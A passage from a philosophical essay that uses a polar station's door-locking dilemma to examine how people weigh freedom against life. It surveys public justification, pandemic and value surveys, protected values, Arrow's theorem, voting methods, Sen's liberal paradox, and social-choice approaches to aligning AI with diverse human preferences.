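Its defenders have several replies. David Estlund designed a version that satisfies its own requirement by limiting whose acceptance counts. This avoids the contradiction but is unlikely to persuade the people whose objections it excludes. Gaus exempted the principle from its own test, which seems reasonable, since a principle for assessing coercive rules does not itself coerce anybody. Larmore gives a simpler answer, basing the requirement on respect, which he thinks people owe one another whether or not they all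 agree that they do. One can consistently hold that a principle is true and that laws must be acceptable to the people they bind. A similar question arises when citizens disagree about whether a particular law meets the requirement. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* argues that the correct view of public justification should prevail even then.

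These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but the critics also object on moral grounds. Enforcing Gaus's test means ranking a person's claim to live only under rules he can accept above the lives that a stricter rule would save. The resident with *k* = 2 rejects that ranking. She wants Confined but cannot have it because of how someone else weighs freedom, and hearing that the test is neutral would not comfort her.

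A defender can admit that the test is not neutral and still say that it treats her better than Confined would treat her neighbour, since Open lets her stay inside but Confined would not let him go out. This is a good reply as long as the danger falls only on people who choose it. If she has to join the rescue party, or if the only doctor keeps going out in storms, his freedom puts her at risk too. The residents would then disagree about which risks they may impose on one another, and no rule about the door could let each of them live by their own ranking.

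### Peace without agreement

John Gray, the British political philosopher, rejects both the hope that pluralism supports liberalism and the search for principles that all reasonable people can accept. Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, describes Gray as the more radical critic, who thinks liberalism embodies one particular set of values and that pluralists should reject it outright. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), Gray proposes that people with different ways of life should aim at a modus vivendi, a settlement that lets them live together in peace. He thinks people with very different aims usually have some reason to want peace, because conflict makes most of those aims harder to achieve, but he does not rank it above every other value.

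Suppose the adventurous residents maintain the station's antenna and the cautious ones run the kitchen. They might agree to leave the door unlocked in summer and require a guide in winter. They can reach this bargain without measuring anyone's *k*, deciding who is reasonable, or thinking the terms are fair. The bargain can therefore include people whom Rawls would call unreasonable, and it may be the best that bitterly divided groups can manage.

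Crowder objects to Gray's related claim that liberalism is defensible only where the local culture already supports it, because people could then appeal to liberal rights only where they need them least. Gray does regard torture and genocide as wrong in every culture, but much unnecessary confinement is less severe than either. The terms of a modus vivendi also depend on bargaining power. If the station gets an antenna that needs no maintenance, the cautious residents will have less reason to keep the door unlocked in summer, even though their neighbours want to go out as much as before.

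## How far people differ in weighing freedom against life

Imposing a ranking would be much less controversial if people who knew the same facts nearly always weighed freedom against life the same way. A director could then weigh them as the residents do and would seldom have to overrule anyone. Most of the evidence on how far people differ comes from surveys. One of the largest took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments restricted freedom to save lives.

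### Rights and health in the pandemic

In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) analysed about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly online survey that ran in 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021 and reached about 1,000 people per country each week. A longer survey in March and April 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea.

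Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that, in a crisis like the current one, they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms for the health and well-being of society. The researchers counted an answer of 6 or more as willing. Respondents also answered questions about letting the government use personal data, control the media or suspend democratic procedures. Early in the pandemic, an average of 77 percent were willing to sacrifice some of their liberties. The share ranged from 42 percent in Japan to 83 percent in China, and was about 61 percent in the United States.

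People within each country also disagree a lot. On the figures above, two Japanese respondents picked at random would give different answers about 49 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with a Chinese respondent raises this only to 55 percent, although no two countries in the study were further apart. Two Chinese respondents would disagree 28 percent of the time. So a director who recruited everyone for the station from one country would still have to deal with disagreement among them.

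How much countries differ also depends on which liberty is being restricted. In the longer survey, Chinese respondents were 39 percentage points more willing than Americans to relax privacy protections. But the two countries barely differed on freedom of movement, which the researchers measured by combining answers about closing borders, advising people to stay at home and arresting people who went out without permission.

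Within countries, disadvantaged people were less willing to give up their rights. The poorest quarter of respondents were 14 percentage points less willing than the richest quarter. People without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than White Americans. In the weekly survey, people with below-average incomes were less willing in every country except Spain. Experience of unfree governments seems to matter too. South Koreans who had left the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans.

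Alsan and colleagues tested whether such survey answers match behaviour. In a separate sample, each participant decided whether they would give $1,000 of the researchers' money to organisations that defend privacy, press freedom or democracy if they were chosen at random. Participants also decided whether the researchers should advertise petitions against vaccine mandates, curfews and lockdowns. Their choices correlated strongly with their survey answers. This is good evidence that people meant what they said, although they were not giving away their own money.

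The samples under-represented people with very low incomes. Giving more weight to the poorer respondents who did take part changed the results little, but it cannot show what people who never answer online surveys would have said. The timing is a more serious limitation. All the responses date from the first year of an emergency that most people expected to end, so they are a weaker guide to what people would accept today or under a permanent danger, like the cold outside the station.

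### Disagreements about facts and about values

Alsan and colleagues use a simple model to explain why people answer such questions differently. Each person perceives a level of risk, *R*, has a threshold, *c*, for each liberty, and gives up the liberty when *R* is greater than *c*. Two people may therefore disagree because one thinks the danger is greater, which is a disagreement about facts, or because one will give up the liberty at a lower level of danger, which may be a disagreement about values.

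Something similar happens at the station. Moving from Open to Supervised reduces freedom by 3 points, so a resident with exchange rate *k* accepts the change only if it prevents more than 3 ÷ *k* deaths per 10,000 people a year. That threshold is 6 deaths if *k* is 0.5 and 30 if *k* is 0.1. According to the accident records, the change would prevent 15. Suppose two residents, one with each threshold, vote against it. The one with the threshold of 6 mistakenly thinks it would prevent only 5, and he changes his mind when the director publishes the records. The other knew the correct figure all along and still votes against it.

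Thresholds depend on people's beliefs about government as well as their values. A woman who has seen a government keep its emergency powers may demand stronger evidence of danger before she grants any, even if she values freedom no more than her neighbour does. This makes the findings about disadvantaged groups harder to interpret. The differences between groups remained when the researchers compared people with similar worries about health, so differences in perceived risk probably do not explain them. But poorer respondents may have had less trust that they would get their rights back, or that restrictions would help people like them. People who supported the party in power were 4 points more willing to give up rights, which also suggests that trust plays a part.

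Alsan and colleagues say they do not try to separate people's perceived risk from their thresholds for accepting restrictions. Their figures therefore show how much people differ in the restrictions they say they would accept, but not how much of that difference comes from their values.

Their experiment does show that beliefs about the facts make some difference. Outside China, a random half of the participants in the longer survey saw a few screens explaining how quickly an epidemic grows, how it can overwhelm hospitals and how public health measures slow it down. This made them more worried about health. Using the random assignment, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in worry, a large change, makes people 16 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their own rights. A second estimate, based on weekly changes in local COVID-19 deaths, was 10.5 points.

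The screens raised people's worry by only about 0.13 standard deviations, so the 16-point estimate implies that seeing them made participants about 2 points more willing on average. Most people who disagreed before reading them would still have disagreed afterwards. Greater worry also had no clear effect on support for restrictions on movement, which are the most relevant to a locked door, though that estimate was imprecise. The experiment gives little reason to expect that a good accident report would bring everyone on the station to agree, although a few screens of text are a weak test of what people would think if they knew all the facts.

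The longer survey also came closer to asking people for an exchange rate between freedom and lives. For several policies, it asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19 the policy would have to save before the respondent would support it. Someone who followed a life-first rule would support any policy that saved at least one life. The table gives the average answers of people who did not see the information.

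| Policy | Lives it would have to save, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Close the border to foreigners | 43 |
| Recommend that people stay at home | 43 |
| Track the phones of infected people | 49 |
| Arrest people who are out without permission | 52 |
| Track everyone's phones | 55 |

These averages are far from what a life-first rule would require, but they are hard to take literally. A recommendation forces nobody to stay at home, yet people wanted it to save almost as many lives as a policy of arrests. All the averages are also near the middle of the scale, where people tend to answer when they have no definite number in mind. The order of the policies is probably more informative than the numbers. People seem to want more lives saved in return for more intrusive measures, but few may have anything as definite as a *k*.

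### The values that most societies share

Researchers can also ask people about their values without mentioning any particular danger. The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known method. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports surveys in which people rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 for a value opposed to their principles to 7 for one of supreme importance. The researchers then averaged the ratings to give a score for each of ten broad types of value, such as security, tradition and power.

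Societies agreed about these values much more than one might expect. In fairly representative samples from 13 nations, people on average ranked benevolence first. Self-direction (independent thought and choice) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tied for second, security came fourth, and power came last. Schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54 ranked the values similarly, though the students put achievement ahead of security. In 83 percent of all the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or higher with the common pattern.

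Even when societies are this similar, people within each one can disagree deeply. If half the residents of a station rate self-direction at 7 and security at 1, and the other half do the reverse, both values average 4. The averages would be the same at a station where everybody agreed and rated both values at 4. Schwartz and Bardi stress that individuals within a society vary a great deal. In the 13 nations, the average ratings of self-direction and security were so close that the difference was not statistically significant, which could mean that most people value the two about equally or that people are sharply divided.

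The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) explains that the relative importance of a person's values guides their actions. Going to church, for instance, may serve tradition and security at the expense of pleasure and self-direction. The survey's questionnaire describes 21 people, and respondents say how much each one is like them. Some respondents say that nearly all of the people described are like them, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends correcting for how each respondent uses the scale before comparing priorities.

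Even with this correction, importance ratings don't reveal exchange rates. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, object that such ratings don't clearly imply how much of one value people would give up for another. A resident who gives freedom a 6 and security a 5 might still agree to a curfew that prevented one death a year. "Security" also includes things other than survival, such as a stable society. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence that people's ratings are related to how they vote, what they buy and which medical specialty they choose. This suggests that the ratings are sincere, but not that they measure *k*.

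### Conditions that patients judge worse than death

The choice between a longer life and other goods is more immediate for people who are seriously ill. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin and two colleagues interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between July 2015 and March 2016. The patients were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. They rated various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

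According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9 percent of the patients rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2 percent said the same of depending on a breathing machine, and 53.9 percent said it of needing care around the clock. Albert (2016), in *Worse than death?...Dependence*, adds that more than 60 percent said the same of being confined to bed. But fewer than 15 percent said this of using a wheelchair, being in constant moderate pain or being unable to leave home.

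Many of these patients evidently did not think that survival was worth having under all conditions. Those who considered life on a ventilator worse than death would not want a rule that kept them alive on one for as long as possible. Whether a hospital may do so against their wishes is a separate question. The low figure for being homebound is equally important for the station, because it means that most of these patients thought staying indoors for the rest of their lives would be better than dying. We cannot infer from this whether they would have stayed indoors to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying, which is closer to the choice that the residents face.

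In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post for CHIBE, a health research centre at the university, Rubin cautions that most of the patients in her study had not experienced the conditions they were rating. People who imagine a single problem tend to think too much about it and too little about the rest of life. The patients may also have imagined the same condition differently. One may have thought of incontinence as an inconvenience, and another as the last stage of dementia. Some of their disagreement may therefore have been about facts rather than values.

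People often adapt to conditions they once dreaded. In *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, 17 of 19 almost completely paralysed patients said they would choose invasive ventilation and a feeding tube again. The sample was small, and it could not include anyone who had refused ventilation and died. *Surrogate Wars* cites a finding that only 18 percent of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 percent of patients who had one were glad. The difference suggests that healthy people misjudge such lives, so a refusal based on imagination alone may rest on a mistake.

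The phrase "worse than death" is also ambiguous. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities* warns that people who use it may be expressing horror at a condition, not saying that they would rather be dead or that doctors should stop treating them. Rubin and her colleagues also mention evidence that some people choose more aggressive treatment as death approaches. A person's answer at sixty may be a poor guide to what she will want at eighty, though by then she may be unable to give another.

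### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people reject any exchange rate between values. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" in *Protected Values* (1997) for values that people resist trading off against others, especially money. A person with a protected value for forests says that no benefit is large enough to justify cutting down an old one. Taken literally, her claim gives the forest lexical priority over every such benefit.

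The American psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when somebody else makes such a trade. He used the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. They condemned him if he chose the money, and they thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation. When he had to choose which of two children to save, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him for taking his time.

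Alsan and colleagues infer from people's willingness to give up civil liberties in the pandemic survey that many citizens do not regard these liberties as sacred. But the survey mostly asked people to give up liberty to protect health and save lives. Someone who regards both free speech and life as sacred could refuse to sell her freedom of speech for any sum and still accept limits on it to save lives.

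Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold protected values. In one experiment, 63 people said whether a large enough benefit could make actions such as causing the extinction of a species acceptable. The researchers then asked some of them to think of such a benefit. Among those who did this for half of the actions, the share of those actions they called unacceptable whatever the benefit fell from 48 to 34 percent. The share hardly changed for the other half.

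In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and included one death for every million people who ate the wheat. Some participants said that a particular harm was unacceptable at any probability, even in exchange for the benefit. In those cases, they still approved the wheat 43 percent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 7.5 percent of the time when the chance of harm rose to one in ten.

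If these respondents believed that no benefit could justify any risk of the harm, they should never have approved the wheat. Their answers suggest a very high exchange rate more than lexical priority. Baron and Leshner considered whether people were instead treating a chance of one in ten million as zero, so they varied the amount of harm in a further experiment. People with protected values were also more willing to accept an action when it would cause fewer instances of harm, which would be surprising if they thought a single instance was already too many.

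Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This seems too strong for some of their results. In their first experiment, 50 students changed only about a tenth of their protected values when challenged. Participants in such studies may also revise an answer because the question suggests that they should. Another study, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that describing outcomes as gains or losses did not affect the choices of people with strong protected values, though it did affect the choices of people with few such values.

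A person can also accept a small risk of death and hold an absolute value without contradiction. Baron and Spranca suggest that protected values are rules about what people may do rather than judgments about how bad an outcome is. The wheat experiment therefore counts against a life-first rule but not against an absolute ban on killing.

These values are not closely tied to social group either. Lim and Baron compared Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and found that religion, race and parents' education had no effect on how many protected values people had, though American women had more than American men. A director could not predict from a resident's background what the resident would refuse to trade.

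### From preferences to a correct ranking

The surveys leave little doubt that people differ widely in the restrictions they would accept for safety. They are weaker evidence of how much people would still differ if they agreed on the facts. The director could reduce the disagreement by publishing the accident records, credibly promising to reopen the door in spring, and letting cautious residents try an outing with a guide. Some residents would probably still disagree, and it would be hard to attribute that to ignorance of the risks.

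This disagreement does not show whether one ranking is correct. People would answer differently if there were one correct exchange rate between freedom and life that was hard to work out, and also if many rates were acceptable. A wide spread of answers therefore does little to decide between these two theories. When a person drops a protected value after two minutes of questioning, that does not show the value was mistaken, since people can also be talked out of true beliefs.

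Perhaps the answers of people with relevant experience should count for more. John Stuart Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures are the best judges of which is better, and by the same reasoning, patients on ventilators know something that healthy people do not. Their answers can correct mistakes about what such a life is like. But people adapt partly by caring less about what they have lost. Suppose the director locks the door for ten years, and then most of the residents say that they no longer miss the ice. They may have discovered that going outside was never worth the risk, or confinement may have dulled their interest in something valuable. Another survey would not settle which, because the answer depends on how much going outside was worth in the first place.

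## Whether different rankings can be combined into one fair rule

If neither argument nor evidence gets the residents to agree, the director could try to combine their rankings by a fair procedure, most obviously a vote. Based on their scores, the original three residents rank the regimes as follows.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.1 | Open | Supervised | Confined |
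| *k* = 0.5 | Supervised | Confined | Open |
| *k* = 2 | Confined | Supervised | Open |

If each resident votes only for a favourite, every regime gets one vote. The director can instead ask them to choose between two regimes at a time. Supervised then beats Open by two votes to one, because the residents with *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 2 prefer it. It also beats Confined by two to one, because the residents with *k* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5 prefer it. Confined beats Open by two to one. These votes rank Supervised first, Confined second and Open third, which is how the resident with *k* = 0.5 ranks them.

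He gets his way because the regimes form a line from strictest to freest, and each resident likes a regime less the further it lies from his or her favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority votes on pairs always produce a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The median voter is the one whose favourite has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other. A stricter proposal loses to the median voter's favourite because the median voter and everyone on the freer side vote against it, and together they are a majority. A freer proposal loses for the same reason.

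Residents who disagree only about *k* have single-peaked preferences over these regimes. A resident ranks Supervised below Confined only if *k* is above 1, and below Open only if *k* is below 0.2, so no resident ranks it last. If the residents differed only in their exchange rates, they could therefore settle the choice by majority vote.

A majority vote might not give a fair answer. It counts how many people prefer a regime but ignores how much the choice matters to them. If the cautious resident's *k* rose from 2 to 200, the result would be the same. A resident at either end of the line could also lose every safety vote the station held.

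### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose the resident with *k* = 2 leaves on the relief ship, and her replacement ranks Confined first, Open second and Supervised last. The newcomer thinks half-measures are worst because a permit office takes away much of the freedom of going out, people still die, and afterwards nobody can say whether the walker or the director was responsible. Her ranking is coherent, but it depends on clear responsibility, which the formula leaves out.

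The votes now come out differently:

- Open beats Supervised, with the votes of the resident with *k* = 0.1 and the newcomer.
- Supervised beats Confined, with the votes of the residents with *k* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5.
- Confined beats Open, with the votes of the resident with *k* = 0.5 and the newcomer.

Whichever regime the director adopts, two of the three residents prefer the same alternative. The group therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each resident has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering such cycles, which he described in 1785.

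Black's result does not help, because the regimes can no longer be arranged on a line that makes every resident's preferences single-peaked. Morreau (2025) leaves the short proof as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. A person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last. But each regime is now some resident's last choice, so whichever regime the director puts in the middle, somebody ranks it last.

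A cycle also gives power to whoever arranges the votes. Suppose the director holds a vote between two regimes, then another between the winner and the third. The regime she keeps out of the first round always wins. If she wants Confined, she starts with Open against Supervised. Open wins, then loses to Confined. The director can therefore choose the result even though every resident has an equal vote in both rounds.

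The director may never encounter a cycle in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles would be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings were equally likely. But people's rankings are not random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. Still, she cannot promise the residents in advance that their votes will produce a ranking.

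### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. Earlier writers had studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead listed conditions that one might expect any fair method to meet, and proved that no method meets them all. The conditions, in their modern form, are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for any consistent rankings that people might have.
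- **Social ordering.** It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everybody else wants.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two. What the residents think of Confined, for example, makes no difference to whether the group ranks Open above Supervised.

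Majority voting on pairs of options meets all five conditions except social ordering. By Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options.

A simplified proof shows the source of the conflict by also assuming that the procedure treats all residents alike and all regimes alike. By independence, it must then settle every two-to-one split in the same way. If it follows the majority, the newcomer's station produces the cycle above, and if it follows the minority, the cycle runs backwards. The only other option is to call every two-to-one split a tie. But suppose two residents rank Open over Supervised over Confined, and the third ranks Confined over Open over Supervised. Open and Supervised each tie with Confined, so they must tie with each other. Yet all three residents prefer Open to Supervised, so by the weak Pareto condition Open must rank above Supervised.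 Arrow's own theorem is stronger because it replaces equal treatment with the weaker condition that there be no dictator.

The theorem shows that no method can work from rankings alone, accept any rankings people submit, and always meet the other four conditions. It does not imply that the original three residents should have had difficulty reaching a ranking, and they had none. A group can still decide by a method that fails one of the conditions, and its members may have good reason to accept the result. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

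The theorem also doesn't show whether one ranking is correct. If the director enforces a life-first rule whatever the residents want, she meets every condition except weak Pareto, which she violates because she would lock the door even if they all preferred Open. Her rule is "imposed" in Arrow's sense. He thought that, without comparisons of utility between people, the only satisfactory general methods are "either imposed or dictatorial", as quoted in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*.

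### Weakening the conditions

The mildest solution is to hope that people's rankings will be similar enough to combine. Discussion may help by leading people to see the options as points on one line, even if they still disagree about which point is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that support this idea, in which people ranked options before and after discussing them, though it says more research is needed. Discussion might persuade the newcomer to think of the regimes only as more or less strict. But her point about responsibility may be a good one, and in that case discussion would have produced a ranking by making her overlook it. If she kept her view, a procedure that accepted only single-peaked rankings would have to reject her ballot.

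The director might instead ask for less than a full ranking. She could, for example, let Open tie with Supervised and Supervised tie with Confined, while Open still beats Confined. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if the group's strict preferences must still be consistent and Arrow's other conditions hold, there is a set of people, each of whom can veto any strict preference of the group. If that set includes everyone, the group prefers one regime to another only when nobody objects. On the original residents' rankings, all three regimes would then tie, so the rule would not help the director choose.

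Most real voting methods for three or more options violate independence. They avoid cycles, but they can produce different results from the same ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. If the options are the station's regimes, the ballots look like this:

| Number of residents | First | Second | Third |
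|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Open | Supervised | Confined |
| 4 | Open | Confined | Supervised |
| 9 | Supervised | Confined | Open |
| 4 | Confined | Open | Supervised |
| 2 | Confined | Supervised | Open |

Under the Borda count, a regime gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Confined wins with 25 points, against 24 for Supervised and 20 for Open. Instant runoff eliminates the regime with the fewest first places, which is Confined with six. Four of its supporters rank Open second and two rank Supervised second, so Open wins by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the regimes two at a time and, when the majorities form a cycle, drops the narrowest. Residents prefer Open to Supervised by 12 to 11, Supervised to Confined by 13 to 10, and Confined to Open by 15 to 8. Dropping Open's narrow majority over Supervised makes Supervised the winner.

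So the same ballots can elect any of the three regimes, depending on the voting method. A director who chose the method after seeing the ballots would be choosing the regime. If the residents agree on a method beforehand, she loses that power, and the losers have a reason to accept the result even if they dislike it. This is probably as much fairness as most groups can get from voting, but a fair procedure does not show that the ranking it produces is right.

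Giving up independence also encourages people to vote insincerely. Suppose two of the four residents who rank Open over Supervised over Confined pretend that Supervised is their favourite. Under the Borda count, Supervised rises to 26 points and beats Confined, their last choice. The group's ranking of Supervised against Confined has changed, although no ballot has changed the order of those two. Borda is said to have replied indignantly to this sort of objection that his scheme was meant for honest people. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that any method that always picks a single winner, accepts any rankings, and could elect any of three or more options either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Voters often know too little about one another to take advantage of this, though in a station of 23 people they might know enough.

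Independence may be too strong a requirement, because where someone ranks Open can indicate how strongly she prefers Supervised to Confined. A resident who puts Supervised and Confined at opposite ends of her list, with Open between them, may well care more about the difference than one who puts them side by side. But this is only a rough sign, and measuring strength of preference directly would be better.

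### Averaging exchange rates

With these scores, the director seems able to do that. Adding up the original three residents' scores gives 5 for Supervised, 3.4 for Confined and −25 for Open, so Supervised wins. If she would rather protect whoever fares worst, she can choose the regime with the highest minimum score, which is Confined at 0, compared with −4 for Supervised and −31 for Open. Both methods meet Arrow's conditions once those conditions are restated for scores.

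Both also assume that a point on one resident's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. Arrow rejected such comparisons because he thought it made no sense to add a magnitude in one person's mind to a magnitude in another's. Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's theorem still holds if we can measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare those strengths between people.

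Averaging the exchange rates seems to avoid the difficulty, since *k* doesn't measure anyone's happiness, but the result can depend on the unit used. Suppose only the residents with *k* = 0.1 and *k* = 2 remain. The director could average the points of freedom that each would give up to prevent a death, or the deaths that each would accept for a point of freedom, which are 10 and 0.5. These two averages imply different exchange rates. She could instead take the geometric mean, the square root of the two rates multiplied together, which gives the same answer in either unit.

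| What the director averages | Combined *k* | Best regime at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Points of freedom per death | 1.05 | Confined |
| Deaths per point of freedom | about 0.19 | Open |
| Geometric mean of either | about 0.45 | Supervised |

The first average gives the cautious resident her favourite, and the second gives the adventurous resident his, although both treat the two rates equally. The results differ because each average implicitly compares the residents. The first implies that a point of freedom matters equally to both. The second implies that preventing a death matters equally to both, and therefore that a point of freedom matters 20 times as much to the adventurous resident. The geometric mean puts that figure at about 4.5. The exchange rates can't establish whether 1, 4.5 or 20 is correct, because a resident's *k* can be the same whether he cares intensely about both freedom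 and life or is fairly relaxed about both.

The director could put everyone on one scale by giving each resident's favourite regime a score of 1 and least favourite a score of 0. For these two residents, Supervised then wins with a total of about 1.58, against 1 for each of the others. But this method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a resident who would be mildly bored indoors counts as much as one who would panic there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about treating someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

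Grades require less information than scores. Each resident could grade each regime as excellent, good, acceptable or terrible, and the director could adopt the one with the highest median grade. With an odd number of residents, this method meets Arrow's conditions as restated for grades, and late in his life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover such methods. But the method works only if the residents mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if residents may apply very different standards, their grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

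Arrow's scepticism about comparing how much different people gain or lose seems exaggerated. The resident who panics indoors clearly loses more from a locked door than a neighbour who would quite like a walk. Rough comparisons are enough when the differences are large, but when they are small, the answer will depend on whose scale the director uses, and she has to defend that choice on moral grounds.

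### AI systems that act on many people's preferences

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model on people's judgments. They typically ask people which of two answers is better, fit one scoring function to the replies, and train the model to score well. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when people disagree, this process combines their preferences in a way that is hard to inspect. They propose that developers use social choice theory, the field that Arrow founded, to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that training methods can violate conditions a fair procedure should meet. The conflict can also begin within one person. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model an individual as having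 several priorities, each with its own complete ranking and utility function. She may be torn over whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers, and not care when the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, but a forced choice records a plain preference in both cases. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a system could learn people's preferences from considerably fewer questions if it let them say they were undecided.

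In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first circulated in December 2025), Spizzirri argues from Berlin's pluralism that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. If values are incommensurable, this is true of any single function, but not of a set of functions, which can leave some pairs of options unranked. Spizzirri accepts that several objectives can represent plural values, but objects that a system must still pick one action, so it would have to weigh the values covertly, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. He thinks an arbitrary choice abandons the claim to follow human values, which seems too strong. If the admissible rates run from 0.1 to 0.5, a director who tosses a coin between Open and Supervised still follows the residents' values in rejecting Confined, and neither of the two remaining regimes is worse than the other. Deciding which functions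 belong in the set is a harder problem, because a set that includes every original resident's rate excludes none of the three regimes.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Perhaps a group should not rank everything. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that your choice to have pink walls or sleep on your belly should stand even if most of your neighbours object. Sen proved that even a very weak version of this principle can conflict with following a preference everyone shares. His example has two people, usually called Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

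| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy Prude's having to read it even more. Prude would like nobody to read it, but thinks it would do less harm to himself than to Lewd. The paradox follows in three steps:

1. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
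2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. He would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by unanimity "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

Sen showed that no procedure for combining rankings can accept every possible set of individual rankings, respect unanimity, let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes, and avoid cycles, in which every outcome ranks below another. Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives does not help, because Sen's result does not assume it.

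The cycle arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. Some economists and philosophers have suggested removing the cycle by excluding such "meddlesome" preferences. But a resident who wants her brother to stay off the ice also has a preference about someone else's life, and most people would consider it decent. A procedure that ignored it would combine only the preferences a liberal approves of.

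The American philosopher Robert Nozick replied, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that rights limit the options a group may rank and are not part of the ranking itself. People first exercise their rights, and the group ranks only the outcomes that remain. Lewd therefore reads the book, Prude does not, and there is nothing left for the two of them to decide together. This avoids the cycle, but both men would have preferred Prude to read the book instead. Sen also concluded that someone who takes personal liberty seriously may have to set aside a unanimous preference, so he and Nozick largely agree about what should happen to the book. Nozick's reply also depends on knowing which rights people have. A director who believed that residents had no right to go outside could lock them in and let them vote only on other matters, such as the dinner menu.

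Another reply is that people may waive their rights. In a retelling quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men agree that Prude alone will read the book. Each voluntarily gives up a right and gets an outcome he prefers to the one that Nozick's approach produces, so liberty and unanimity seem compatible. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so he has a reason to break the agreement. Somebody would have to check that he was reading it, and a society that inspects people's private reading to enforce such bargains is not obviously liberal. Such bargains also become harder to arrange as more people are involved.

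### Letting each person live by their own ranking

Sen's paradox concerns a planner who wants to rank whole states of society, including what each person does in private. The station could instead let each resident choose a regime. The resident with *k* = 0.1 would get a key to the outer door, the resident with *k* = 0.5 would go out with a guide, and the resident with *k* = 2 would stay indoors. All three would get their favourite, which no vote between the regimes could achieve, and the director would not need to compare their exchange rates. Many societies already treat diet, sport and religion roughly this way.

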